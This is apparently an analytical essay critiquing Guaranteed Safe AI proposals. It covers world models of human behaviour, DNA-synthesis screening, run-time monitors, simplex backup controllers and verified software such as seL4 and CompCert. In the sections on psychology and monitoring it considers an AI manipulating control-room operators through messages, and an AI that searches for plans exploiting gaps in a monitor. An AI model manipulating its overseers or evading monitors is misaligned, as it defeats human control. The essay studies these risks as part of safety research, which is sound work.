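The GS AI proposals mostly avoid predicting people, because people are far too complicated to simulate from their cells upwards and, unlike the weather, can change what they do in response to a forecast.

### Proving safety for everything people might do

The nondeterministic models that Dalrymple and colleagues recommend for people give each person a set of possible behaviours, some of which may involve chance. If H contains every combination of these behaviours, the verifier has to prove that

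for every h in H, the probability of harm under h is at most the agreed limit.

The proof needs no theory of psychology, but how much it is worth depends on the size of H.

Suppose a country has 10 million households, each able to draw up to 10 kilowatts, and power stations that can supply 40 gigawatts. If H lets every household switch anything on or off at any moment, total demand can jump from zero to 100 gigawatts. No dispatch plan can meet that demand, so the verifier rejects them all, including plans that operators have used safely for years.

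At the other extreme, the designer could assume that households act independently, but this could greatly underestimate swings in total demand because many people watch the same television programmes. If each household's demand typically varies by 1 kilowatt, independent variations would mostly cancel and the total would vary by only about 3 megawatts. When England lost a World Cup semi-final on penalties in July 1990, British demand jumped by about 2,800 megawatts.

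A cap on the joint change is the obvious compromise.

| What the model lets the households do | Change in total demand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anything, at any moment | up to 100 GW | Sound, but every plan fails |
| Change together by at most 3 GW in five minutes | up to 3 GW | Plans with enough fast reserve pass, but the model is sound only if the cap is true |
| Act independently | typically about 3 MW | Nearly every plan passes, but the model is unsound |

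The 3-gigawatt cap is an empirical claim about a society, not a law of physics, so it can stop being true. If a million electric cars with 7-kilowatt chargers all start charging when the price falls at midnight, demand rises by 7 gigawatts.

Engineers can sometimes replace part of such a claim with equipment. Many Italian households have contracts for 3 kilowatts, and the meter cuts off the supply if they exceed the limit for too long. A stricter meter that acted at once would hold 10 million households to 30 gigawatts, which the power stations can supply. But it would also stop people from running the oven and washing machine together, and it would not prevent everyone from switching off at the same moment.

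### Can anyone prove that a DNA sequence is harmless?

Living things are hard to model even when nobody is making choices. DNA synthesis machines produce strands of DNA to order, mostly for research and medicine. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using an AI that approves a sequence only if the risk of harmful uses stays below a conservative bound. Under their specification, the AI would reject anything that could help produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other substances harmful to health, and accept sequences with beneficial uses. Its world model would describe "the relationship between molecular structures and pathology".

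That short phrase covers a large part of biology. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says a similar proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Dickson argues that precisely predicting what a new virus would do to someone would require simulating the virus and the whole body for years. For comparison, he cites a 2022 simulation that covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and all of them are more complicated.

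Simulation has improved a good deal since then. Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, simulated the complete life cycle of a bacterium, including metabolism, DNA copying, growth and division. According to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*, the 105-minute cycle took six days of computing, and the simulated cells finished within two minutes of the real time on average. At that speed, simulating one such cell for a year would take about 82 years. However, researchers had stripped this bacterium down to fewer than 500 genes, and the simulation did not track individual atoms.

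The simulation also has no proven limit on its error. The team refined it repeatedly against experiments on the same kind of cell, which is a good way to build a model but gives little evidence of how it would perform on an unfamiliar virus in a human cell. Thornburg and colleagues point out that chance events make every simulated cell different. A follow-up study, *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes*, uses the average of 50 simulated cells as its input, assuming, for example, that DNA copying begins 5 minutes into the cycle and ends at 50 minutes. This is a sensible way to connect two models for research, but a proof would have to cover all 50 cells as well as those that nobody simulated.

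Learned models avoid much of the computation. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence without simulating how the protein folds. But its confidence scores are estimates, not bounds on its error. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 400 works, separates scientific world models from physical ones for a related reason. An engineer can often check a physical prediction against equations or a simulator, but a scientific prediction typically needs an experiment because people only partly understand the mechanisms.

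Defenders of GS AI reply that Dickson asks for more precision than a proof needs. A virus has to enter a cell to infect it. If a verifier could show that none of the proteins encoded by a sequence would help a virus enter a human cell, it could rule out infection without simulating a body. This check would be a sound over-approximation, though it would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies. It is much more plausible than simulating a body, but it still needs a model of protein interactions that never misses a dangerous case. It also covers only infection, while the proposed specification covers every kind of harm to health.

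In the same paper, Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a much easier goal, a synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. An expert body would supply a list of known hazards and a rule for deciding whether an ordered sequence matches an entry. Engineers would then prove that the machine never makes a matching sequence. The proof requires the list, the rule and a description of the machine, but no model of the human body.

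This narrower property is worth having, and people could realistically check it. It guarantees that the machine obeys the list. Biologists must decide what belongs on the list, and the guarantee doesn't cover hazards that nobody has recognised. Grid engineers can similarly simplify their task by requiring that no district lose power for more than an hour, rather than that nobody come to harm. But limiting outages is different from limiting harm, as the deaths after the Iberian blackout showed.

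### People respond to the model

Bacteria don't read forecasts, but electricity customers do. Let f be the evening demand that a grid operator forecasts, in gigawatts. The operator sets a higher price when f is higher, so customers use less, and actual demand is

D = 40 − b(f − 40),

where b measures how strongly they respond. A forecast of 40 is exactly right. If b is 0.5 and the operator forecasts 44, demand comes out at 38. If the operator uses each evening's demand as the next forecast, the following values are 41, 39.5 and 40.25, so the forecast soon settles. If b is 1.5, even a forecast of 42 leads to 37, then 44.5, 33.25 and 50.1. The swings grow although the operator has accurate data every evening.

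The economist Robert Lucas made a broader version of this point in 1976, now known as the *Lucas critique*. Economists had estimated relationships from past data, such as the one between inflation and unemployment, and used them to compare policies. Lucas objected that these relationships depend on what people expect the government to do. If a government tries to exploit one of them, people's expectations change and the relationship may disappear.

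Machine-learning researchers call the same effect *performative prediction*. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, who introduced the name in 2020, proved that, under certain conditions, repeatedly retraining a model on people's latest behaviour leads to a stable result if people respond weakly enough to the model. This is reassuring about accuracy but not about safety, because people's behaviour at that stable point may be harmful.

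A verifier therefore needs a separate set H(π) of possible human responses for each policy π that the AI might follow, instead of one fixed set H. The data cover only policies that somebody has already tried, and Dalrymple and colleagues say developers should assume that powerful AI will create unfamiliar situations.

People may respond to the guarantee as well. If a hospital's managers learn that the risk of a long blackout is provably below 0.1% a year, they may spend less on backup generators. The proof about blackout risk would still be correct, but a blackout would kill more people. A specification about harm would have to allow for that response too.

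### How well do simulated people match real ones?

Language models can imitate people, but recent tests give several reasons not to run thousands of simulated customers and take the range of their behaviour as H.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested "digital twins", language models each given one person's answers to more than 500 questions. Across 164 new outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article, the average correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's was only 0.20. On a scale where 1 is perfect accuracy, the twins scored 0.748, models given only 14 demographic facts about each person scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629. The twins also varied less than the people did, which is a serious fault for a safety proof because a set H built from them would leave out things that real people do.

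Predicting a group could be easier than predicting an individual. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 45 models predict the way groups of people spread their answers across the options in 20 datasets. A perfect match scores 100, and treating every option as equally likely scores 0. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below 0. Larger models did better, so newer ones may well score higher. But training models to follow instructions improved their predictions on questions where people mostly agree and worsened them on questions where people differ.

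Predicting what people do online is a harder test than predicting what they say in a survey. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) found that language models predicted real users' behaviour substantially worse than human annotators did from the same records.

For an AI that acts on the world, the most important question is how behaviour changes when somebody intervenes. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used data from an experiment on climate attitudes and behaviour with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Three small language models predicted individual answers almost as well as simple regressions did, but their errors in estimating the interventions' effects were twice as large (about 9 percentage points, compared with 4.4 for the regressions). Across countries, the realism of the models' answers had almost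 no correlation (0.10) with the accuracy of their estimated effects.

Li and Ji then chose the prompt that gave the most realistic answers, as a developer without experimental results would have to do. In eight of nine cases, this prompt made the estimates of the effects worse, partly because the models linked beliefs and actions too closely. The correlation between believing in climate change and acting on it was 0.11 in the human data but 0.39 in one model's answers.

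In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) compared simulated participants with real ones from two field trials that promoted COVID-19 vaccination. In the Swedish trial, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points among the participants whose data were reserved for testing the models. Four models trained on related studies estimated the effect at 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. Training the models on a fifth of the trial's own data made their simulated vaccination rates look right. But their estimates of the treatment effects mostly reproduced random variation in that small sample, and their errors were no easier to distinguish from chance than those of a forecast that the treatments had no effect.

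These experiments used older or smaller models. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, got much better results with recent ones. She gave the models researchers' plans for economics studies and asked them to forecast the results, rather than simulate individuals. The results became public only after the models' training data ended. Across 862 effects from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a forecast based on the average effect in the other papers. The models also gave 80% prediction intervals, which contained the result about 80% of the time. These intervals were wider for effects that were harder to predict, which is how a world model should represent its uncertainty.

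So the poor results with simulated people are not a permanent limit on what AI can predict about society, but they do suggest that success in one setting is weak evidence of success in another. *Validating language models as study participants* criticises researchers who replicate some human results with a language model and then argue that it can stand in for people more broadly.

Even Vivalt's forecasts fall far short of what a proof needs. If a safety argument depends on ten independent effects each staying within a range that holds 80% of the time, all ten will do so only 11% of the time. Wider ranges would fail less often, but someone would have to check them. Showing with 95% confidence that a range holds at least 99.99% of the time takes about 30,000 independent results without a miss. Vivalt's main sample had 1,459 results, many from the same papers. It also consisted of interventions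 that researchers considered worth studying, not ones that an AI selected because they looked good in the model.

### The challenge from human psychology

Defenders of GS AI intend it partly for systems that might understand human psychology well enough to exploit it, which would make them unsafe to talk to. A critic who broadly agrees with Hatfield-Dodds asked how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or write a specification that forbids exploiting it. Hatfield-Dodds calls the claim that useful sound over-approximations are feasible "risible", and wants to see a demonstration. He also complains that advocates present GS AI as necessary for AI in general but restrict it to closed, well-understood domains when they discuss its feasibility.

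The challenge is hard to meet directly. An AI might, for example, send written messages to the operators in a control room. As with the old database and its unknown bugs, a model that allows every reaction would block every message, even "good morning". Ruling out a reaction would require showing that no possible text causes it, even text from a system more persuasive than any human, and psychologists have nothing close to such a result.

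One way round the problem is to limit how the AI can affect people. Operators could accept only a dispatch schedule from it, together with a proof that the schedule meets the specification and that no other schedule does. The AI could then choose only whether to submit the schedule or refuse, which conveys at most one bit. If it submits a schedule every five minutes and operators switch it off for the day after its first refusal, it can send about 8 bits a day, which is too little for a persuasive message.

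This guarantee against manipulation through messages is strong and doesn't depend on psychology, but it doesn't cover the AI's other effects on people. A schedule still determines who has electricity, and if it also sets prices, it influences 10 million households. Many useful tasks also have no unique answer, so engineers would have to add tie-breaking rules or accept a wider channel.

The designer can also restrict the tasks. Defenders concede that GS AI is a poor fit for chatbots and for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. They hope that many narrow applications will add up to broad coverage. The guarantee can be as strong as the model allows, but it covers only the narrow task, so people who want an AI to teach, advise or negotiate will use one without a guarantee. The critic who raised the psychology challenge asked what fraction of economically valuable work would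 remain under such limits. This matters because the case for GS AI as a general answer to dangerous AI depends on that fraction being large.

Finally, the designer can keep people in the model and accept weaker evidence about them. For the grid with the 3-gigawatt cap, the overall risk has two parts:

risk of a blackout ≤ risk while the cap holds + risk that the cap fails.

Suppose engineers prove that the first part is below one in a million per year. For the second, they have 30 years of records in which demand never broke the cap. If the years are independent and equally risky, those records show with 95% confidence only that the risk of a failure is below about 10% a year. The bound on the total is therefore also about 10%. To lower it, engineers need either better evidence about people or equipment that enforces the cap.

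## Can run-time monitoring make up for an imperfect model?

The grid in the last example might run for 30 years before household demand jumps by more than the 3 gigawatts that its model allows. Operators would like warning before that happens. A *run-time monitor* compares incoming data with the world model during operation and triggers a fallback when they disagree. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend one for GS AI systems, along with a trustworthy backup that can bring them to a safe state. If the verifier also approves the AI for only a limited period at a time, each new proof can start from fresh measurements, so prediction errors have less time to grow.

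In the revised thesis for ARIA, Dalrymple adds that the monitor should above all check the safety proof's assumptions about the environment. Here, that would mean measuring how fast demand changes and switching to a more cautious dispatcher, which holds more reserve, when a jump comes close to 3 gigawatts.

### Proving only that the backup can take over

Engineers have combined untrusted controllers with trusted ones since the 1990s, in a design called the *simplex architecture*. A high-performance *advanced controller* normally runs the system, and a simpler *baseline controller* takes over when a decision module finds that the system is about to become unsafe. According to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), engineers certify the decision module and the baseline controller in advance, so bugs in the advanced controller can't make the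 system unsafe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which takes over a fighter aircraft that is about to hit the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up.

It can be hard to prove that even a backup controller is safe in every situation. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, avoid this by checking individual backup plans during operation. The decision module always stores one plan that has already passed, such as "brake to a stop and stay there". Each step then goes as follows:

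1. The advanced controller proposes its next command.
2. The backup controller produces a plan that begins with that command and then brings the system to safety.
3. The decision module checks the whole plan against the world model, for every disturbance that the model allows.
4. If the plan passes, it replaces the stored one. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the stored plan stays.
5. The system carries out the first command of the stored plan.

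The safety proof is by induction. The stored plan is safe at the start, only another safe plan can replace it, and the rest of a safe plan is still safe after its first command. Both controllers can therefore be wrong without causing harm, as long as the model is right.

Under this scheme, the advanced controller's next command only has to leave the system in the *recoverable region*, the set of states from which some safe plan exists. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers the complaint that guarantees will only cover short periods by citing this design, in which the advanced controller needs checking only about two steps ahead. A long-range proof is still needed, because every backup plan must end in a state that is safe indefinitely, but indefinite safety is much easier to prove for a parked car than for a car in traffic.

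Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on 15 simulated F-16 aircraft flying across a circle towards one another. With collision-avoidance neural networks alone, two aircraft collided. With the simplex design, the closest pair stayed 1,500.5 feet apart, just over the required 1,500. The design could handle the simulation's 240 variables because its decision module checks one plan at a time instead of every possible state. Certificates for a whole state space can usually handle only two or three variables. But the module checked each plan by simulating a single course of events, with no allowance for error in the model. Real aircraft that strayed from the simulation by a foot might have broken the requirement, though they would not have collided. In a separate test with seven simulated robots, the check did allow for sensor errors or disturbances, and took about two milliseconds.

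A decision module that rejected every new plan would also be safe. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) makes the same point about neural network monitors, which can achieve safety by blocking everything. The recoverable region therefore has to be large enough for the AI to be useful inside it.

### How much time there is to recover

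A car travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 5 m/s² stops in 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres. If it takes half a second to detect an obstacle and apply the brakes, the car covers another 10 metres, so the proof requires 50 metres of clear road but no forecast of the traffic for the rest of the journey.

The general condition is

detection time + switching time < time until the system leaves the recoverable region.

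If a stationary obstacle is 60 metres ahead, the car has one second before it leaves the recoverable region, 40 metres from the obstacle, so a half-second delay is short enough. If the obstacle is 48 metres ahead, the car has only 0.4 seconds, and the same delay will make the backup fail.

Suppose the road is wet and the brakes achieve only 2.5 m/s². The car needs 80 metres to stop, or 90 with the delay. A monitor might not discover this in time, because the car can drive at a steady speed for an hour, matching the model perfectly, without using its brakes. The monitor compares the model with how the car behaves while the advanced controller is in charge, but recovery depends on how it behaves once the backup takes over. Engineers can test the brakes regularly or assume the worst road surface from the start, but either way they need a sound model of the backup. Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge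 that their method assumes an accurate model of the system, but say that traditional control theory does too.

### How well do current monitors work?

Some monitors have statistical guarantees. *Koopman-Corrected DeePC with Conformal Safety Certificates for Transient Frequency Control* (2026) applies *conformal prediction* to forecasts of a power grid's frequency. It simulates many disturbances and records the largest prediction error in each run, relative to the error expected at that moment. With 99 runs, for example, it can set a safety margin just wide enough to cover 95 of these errors. In a new scenario of the same kind, the margin has at least a 95% chance of covering every prediction error in the run.

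A lot depends on the words "of the same kind". *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses conformal prediction to limit a robot monitor's false alarms, and notes that the limit holds only if new runs are statistically interchangeable with the earlier ones. They may not be when the world has changed in a way that nobody modelled, which is when people most need the monitor.

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that needs no earlier runs. A *barrier certificate* gives each state a number that is at least 1 in unsafe states and doesn't rise on average as the system moves. If the starting state's number is 0.05, the system has at most a 5% chance of ever becoming unsafe. A certificate learned from data may be wrong, so the monitor tests it by keeping a score that starts at 1, grows when the certificate's number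 rises and shrinks when it falls. If the certificate is valid, the score can't grow on average, so it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

In simulations with valid certificates and a 5% limit on false alarms, the false alarm rate was at most 0.9% from any starting state. When the certificates were invalid, about 80% of starting states produced alarms more than 5% of the time. Cao and colleagues also tested a robot arm with faults such as rotated commands. The arm left its safe area in 83 of 180 runs without the monitor, but in only 19 when the monitor could stop it by raising an alarm. For this test they chose a setting that raises alarms early but only limits false alarms to about 27%. With the limit at 10%, the arm left the safe area in 40 runs. In most of the runs where the monitor failed to stop the arm in time, the arm got out within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had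 built up.

Fewer false alarms usually mean slower detection. Suppose a grid's monitor restarts every day and limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% a day, which allows about 18 false alarms a year. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year below 5%, the score that triggers an alarm has to rise from 20 to 7,300. If a fault makes the score double every ten minutes, the alarm comes after 128 minutes instead of 43.

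Even a very accurate monitor can raise the alarm late. The one in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) caught 99% of failures with 3% false alarms, but typically ten steps after the failure had begun. To test whether there was still time to recover, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, returned simulated robots to saved points in failed runs, then either let them carry on or ran a fixed recovery routine first. Of 66 failures in one setting, only 34 contained any point from which the robot had a good chance of finishing its task. In half of those 34, the last such point came by about step 64 of 220. One simple monitor caught 88% of the failures, but its alarms came at step 133 on average.

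That monitor's false-alarm rate was also 7.25% on new runs, although Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues had tuned it for 5%. A more sophisticated monitor, tuned for the same rate, reached 26.5%. For the two strongest robot policies, the researchers could not show that any monitor was better than never intervening. But they counted time lost to restarts, not injuries, and a safety engineer would accept many more false alarms to prevent an injury.

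Most of these guarantees limit false alarms, but safety depends on how often the monitor misses a real failure. A monitor that never raised an alarm would meet any limit on false alarms. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that guaranteeing detection would require data from failed runs as well as successful ones. Researchers can collect thousands of failures from simulated robots, but they can't collect 300 national blackouts to show that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of them.

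Proving the monitor's own software correct is easier. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026) uses the proof assistant Lean to do this for a monitor in settings where people work alongside robots. The proof shows that the monitor applies its danger thresholds correctly, but people still have to choose the thresholds.

### Slow harms and missing signs

The timing condition is easiest to meet when a harm has early signs, develops more slowly than the equipment can react, and leaves a safe state to return to. Many harms that a multi-scale model is supposed to cover lack at least one of these features.

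| Harm | When a monitor could detect it | Time left to recover | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car hits an obstacle 60 m ahead | within half a second | 1 second | parked |
| Voltage cascade, as in Spain in 2025 | within seconds | less than 24 seconds | a grid with enough voltage control already connected |
| A message reveals a secret | after it has gone out | none | none |
| Operators forget how to run the grid without AI | perhaps at the next emergency | months of retraining | none in the meantime |

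Automatic equipment could have acted within the 24 seconds of the Spanish cascade, but an alarm that depended on a human response would have been useless.

Slow harms leave more time to respond but can take much longer to detect. If an AI dispatcher raises the yearly risk of a prolonged blackout from 0.2% to 1%, a monitor that detects only blackouts will take 100 years on average to register the first one. It has to track warning signs instead, such as a shortage of power stations able to control voltage, and somebody has to know which signs matter. The backup may also get worse while the AI runs. If the backup is a team of human operators, the recoverable region shrinks as they lose practice, even if every electrical measurement looks normal.

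Dalrymple and colleagues recognise that switching off an AI isn't always safe, and give the example of a self-driving car in motion. The car can reach a safe state within a few seconds, but a national grid has to keep running, so its backup must be able to do the whole job, perhaps less efficiently, for as long as the main AI is off. Dividing the grid into components with their own backups can help, but one component's safe state may endanger the others, as happened in Spain when generators disconnected.

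A monitor can also miss a harm because it measures the wrong things. Cao and colleagues warn that a system may move towards danger without triggering an alarm if the certificate still appears to hold. If hospitals spend less on generators because they trust the grid, no sensor on the grid will record it. A modeller who left hospital generators out of the world model probably won't have arranged to monitor them either, so the same omission can weaken both the proof and the monitoring. Data about people might reveal some of these changes, but deciding which are abnormal requires a model of normal human behaviour, which is hard to build.

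### Does a monitor concede that there is no guarantee?

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* relies on monitoring in its main example, the table-tennis robot. Because the simulated springs have no certified limit on their error, the essay suggests that a monitor could detect when real data depart from the model and switch to a backup controller. The robot played well without a guarantee. In *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis*, D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues (2024) report that it won 13 of 29 matches against people. It won all its matches against beginners and none against the most advanced players.

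Table tennis is a low-stakes test for this proposal, because a bad shot only loses a point. A monitor could detect an error in the contact model only after the ball had left the racket, too late to correct that shot. A similar delay in a surgical robot could injure the patient.

*Physics Models for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Professional-Level Robot Table Tennis* (Conti, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the simulator behind a Sony AI robot that can compete with professionals. Adding a neural network to the model of racket contact helped reduce the typical error in predicting where the ball lands by 59%. The robot needed this accuracy because skilled opponents search for shots it can't handle, and so can repeatedly exploit small modelling errors. An AI that searches for plans could exploit the gaps in a monitor in the same way.

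Hatfield-Dodds thinks run-time monitoring is an excellent idea, but says it would be "entirely pointless" if its advocates believed they had a guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues present it as "defence in depth", the use of several layers of protection. This is normal in engineering. Airlines inspect wings for cracks even though designers have calculated that the wings can bear their loads, and the inspections don't imply that the calculations were worthless. A GS AI proof also holds only relative to a world model, so it makes sense to keep checking the model.

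Hatfield-Dodds is right, though, that the monitor changes what advocates can claim. If the model has a 1% chance each year of being dangerously wrong, and the monitor and backup prevent harm in 90% of those cases, the remaining risk is 0.1% a year. But both starting figures are estimated, not proved, and the 90% has to apply to errors that nobody foresaw. If those errors mostly involve things that the monitor doesn't measure, the true prevention rate could be close to zero.

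Monitoring also weakens the case for building a large world model. Auto GCAS needs a model of how the aircraft flies and a map of the terrain, but it doesn't need a model of the pilot, even though nobody has proved the pilot safe. Where harm is fast, local and easy to measure, a small model of the backup and its surroundings may be enough. A multi-scale model is most needed for harms that spread through markets, institutions and people's habits, which a monitor is also most likely to detect too late.

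## What do verified computers and AI-written proofs show about feasibility?

Monitors and backup controllers run on computers, so a guarantee that relies on them also relies on the computers' software and chips. Computing is also the field where engineers have come closest to what GS AI proposes. They have used proofs to link several levels of description, from a security policy down to the instructions a processor executes, and carmakers now sell vehicles that run the verified software.

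The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware directly, so a single bug in it can do any kind of damage. A microkernel leaves out everything that can run outside the kernel. According to *seL4* (Heiser, 2026), seL4 has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, while mainstream operating systems have tens of millions. Its main job is to isolate programs so that a fault in one cannot spread to the others.

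### From a security policy to machine code

Suppose a car's music player asks the kernel for access to the brakes' memory. Each level describes this event differently.

| Level | What happens | Link to the level below |
|---|---|---|
| Security policy | The music player may not change the brakes' memory | Proof that the specification enforces the policy |
| Specification | A request without permission returns an error and changes nothing | Proof that the C code follows the specification |
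| C code | The kernel looks up the player's permissions and finds none | Automatic proof that the machine code means the same |
| Machine code | A comparison fails and the processor jumps to the error routine | A formal description of the processor's instructions |
| Processor | Transistors switch | No proof, only the manufacturer's design and testing |

A refinement proof links seL4's C code to its specification by showing that the code never does anything the specification rules out. This property is the soundness condition for abstractions, applied to software. The seL4 team established it through an intermediate version, with one proof that this version refines the specification and another that the C code refines this version.

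The seL4 proof holds whatever the programs running on the kernel do, even if they are buggy or malicious. When households drawing electricity were allowed to behave just as freely, every plan failed. The seL4 proof can allow this freedom because the kernel checks every request and the processor stops programs from touching memory that the kernel has not given them.

The first proof of the seL4 kernel took 11 person-years, excluding work on general tools, and 200,000 lines of proof for about 8,500 lines of C. It uncovered 144 defects in the C code, after early use had exposed 16. According to *seL4: Formal Verification of an Operating-System Kernel* (Klein et al., 2010), if the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel can't crash, run forever or let an attacker inject code into it, among other guarantees.

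Since then the proofs have grown to well over a million lines. In *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*, Heiser (2021) announced the first extension of the proofs to machine code on a 64-bit processor design. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that in 2026 the company Proofcraft completed the security proofs for 64-bit Arm processors, and proved that a version for real-time systems follows its specification on RISC-V. However, for 64-bit x86 processors, the kind in most laptops, the Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists a proof that the code follows the specification but no security proofs. All the proofs assume that the kernel runs on a single processor core.

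Heiser reports that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. At that rate, a specification ten times as large as seL4's would take 1,100 person-years to verify, while ten separate modules, each the size of seL4's, would take 110. Heiser calls this sort of saving highly optimistic, because the modules' specifications would add up to more than the undivided one, and a microkernel's functions depend on one another too much to separate. Software that runs on top of the kernel is easier to divide. Most components of LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, have fewer than 500 lines, and engineers can verify each one separately because seL4 enforces the interfaces between them. Heiser expects the verification of LionsOS to finish in 2027.

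### Fourteen translations in a row

A *compiler* translates programs written in languages such as C into instructions for a processor. A compiler bug can turn a correct program into a faulty one, and a proof about the original would then not hold for the compiled version. The seL4 team addresses this by checking the output of an ordinary compiler, while the CompCert project provides a proof about the compiler itself.

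Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes CompCert, which translates a large subset of C in 14 passes through eight intermediate languages. For each pass, Leroy proved that if the input program never performs an undefined operation, such as reading past the end of an array, the output program has the same observable behaviour. If every pass preserves behaviour, so does the whole sequence. Leroy calls this trivial to prove because each pass produces code in the language that the next pass takes as input.

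CompCert took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of proof-assistant code, 76% of which is the correctness proof. Programs it compiled ran only 7% slower than those from a standard compiler with basic optimisation. According to the CompCert project, the compiler now supports almost all of the 2011 C standard on four processor families.

One pass divides its work the way GS AI does. It assigns a program's many temporary values to a few storage slots in the processor, so that no two values need the same slot at once. The algorithm that searches for an assignment is hard to prove correct, so Leroy left it unproved and verified a small checker instead. If the assignment is wrong, the checker rejects it and compilation stops.

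Leroy also lists what people still have to trust, including the unverified parts at either end of the compiler, the proof assistant, the tools that turned CompCert's own code into a working program, and the formal definitions of C and of the processor's language. He considers these definitions perhaps the most delicate item. If the definition of C differs from what programmers mean by C, the final program can be wrong even when every pass is correct.

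### A helicopter that hackers could not take over

From 2012 the US defence research agency DARPA ran a programme called HACMS, which tested verified software against professional attackers. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the first trials, on a small quadcopter. (Kathleen Fisher now heads ARIA.) A "Red Team" had six weeks with the original software and all its source code. It took control of the quadcopter in flight and shut out the legitimate operator.

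Researchers then rebuilt the software with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They proved that it makes no memory errors, drops every message without valid credentials, and eventually delivers every valid message that arrives to the motor controller. They used assume-guarantee contracts to combine proofs about the components. The Red Team got another six weeks, again with full access to the source code and design documents, and failed to break in.

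The programme moved on to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter with room for two optional pilots. The attackers started with control of the on-board computer's camera software but could not reach the flight controls from there. Ammann cites the trials, some of which had people on board, as evidence that verified components can withstand sustained attack on real systems.

The attackers, however, were not allowed to touch the aircraft or attack its hardware. Radio jamming was also excluded, because the proof covered only messages that arrived. No one proved that the helicopter would stay in the air, and an authorised operator could still crash it.

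Critics of GS AI make the same point about NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a tool called PropCheck to check every state that the design of the rover's landing-navigation computer could reach, which ruled out design errors for all legal inputs. This guarantee covered only one component of the mission, and did not extend to the parachute, the wind or a faulty transistor. The critics cite figures showing that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would be well worth having but would cut the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

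### Why the levels of a computer fit together

Engineers build digital circuits to suppress small physical variations. In a simplified circuit, 0 volts stands for the digit 0 and 1 volt for the digit 1. If a logic gate receives 0.9 volts, it treats this as a 1 and outputs something much closer to 1 volt. Suppose each gate passes on at most a tenth of the error it receives and adds at most 0.05 volts. By the formula for contracting systems, the total error stays below 0.056 volts however many gates the signal passes through, far less than the 0.5 volts that would turn a 1 into a 0. A clock also makes every gate wait until its inputs have settled. The digital description is therefore nearly exact, and proofs about software don't need to include a margin for voltage errors.

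Computers have a second advantage in that people specify their interfaces before building them. A processor's designers publish a list of instructions and what each one does, then build a chip to match, so any mismatch is an error in the chip. When researchers model a power grid or a human cell, the system already exists, and they have to correct the model wherever it differs from the system.

Software is also easy to copy exactly, and an engineer can confirm in seconds that the program on a machine is, bit for bit, the one in the proof. But checking that a DNA synthesizer matches its formal description requires inspecting the hardware for defects and hidden changes. Ammann lists this among the open problems for verified products, because a buyer needs good reason to believe that the proof applies to the system being sold.

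Because of these advantages, seL4's success is only weak evidence that people could join the levels of a grid, an epidemic or an economy. It does show that long chains of proof are practical when engineers design the levels to fit together.

### Where the physics gets through

Even a computer's hardware does not always behave as a proof assumes. In 2014 researchers described *Rowhammer*, an attack in which a program rapidly and repeatedly reads the same rows of a memory chip. This disturbs the electric charge in neighbouring rows and can change a 0 to a 1 in memory that the program has no permission to write to. The attack uses only legal instructions and does not depend on a kernel bug. Heiser says that under such conditions "all bets are off" for seL4's proofs.

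Spectre, which became public in 2018, exploits a different gap. To save time, modern processors predict which instructions will come next and run them early. When the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the discarded instructions have already moved some data into fast memory. By timing its own memory accesses, an attacker's program can work out what that data was, and so read secrets it isn't allowed to see. The processor may follow its published instruction list throughout, because the list doesn't specify timing.

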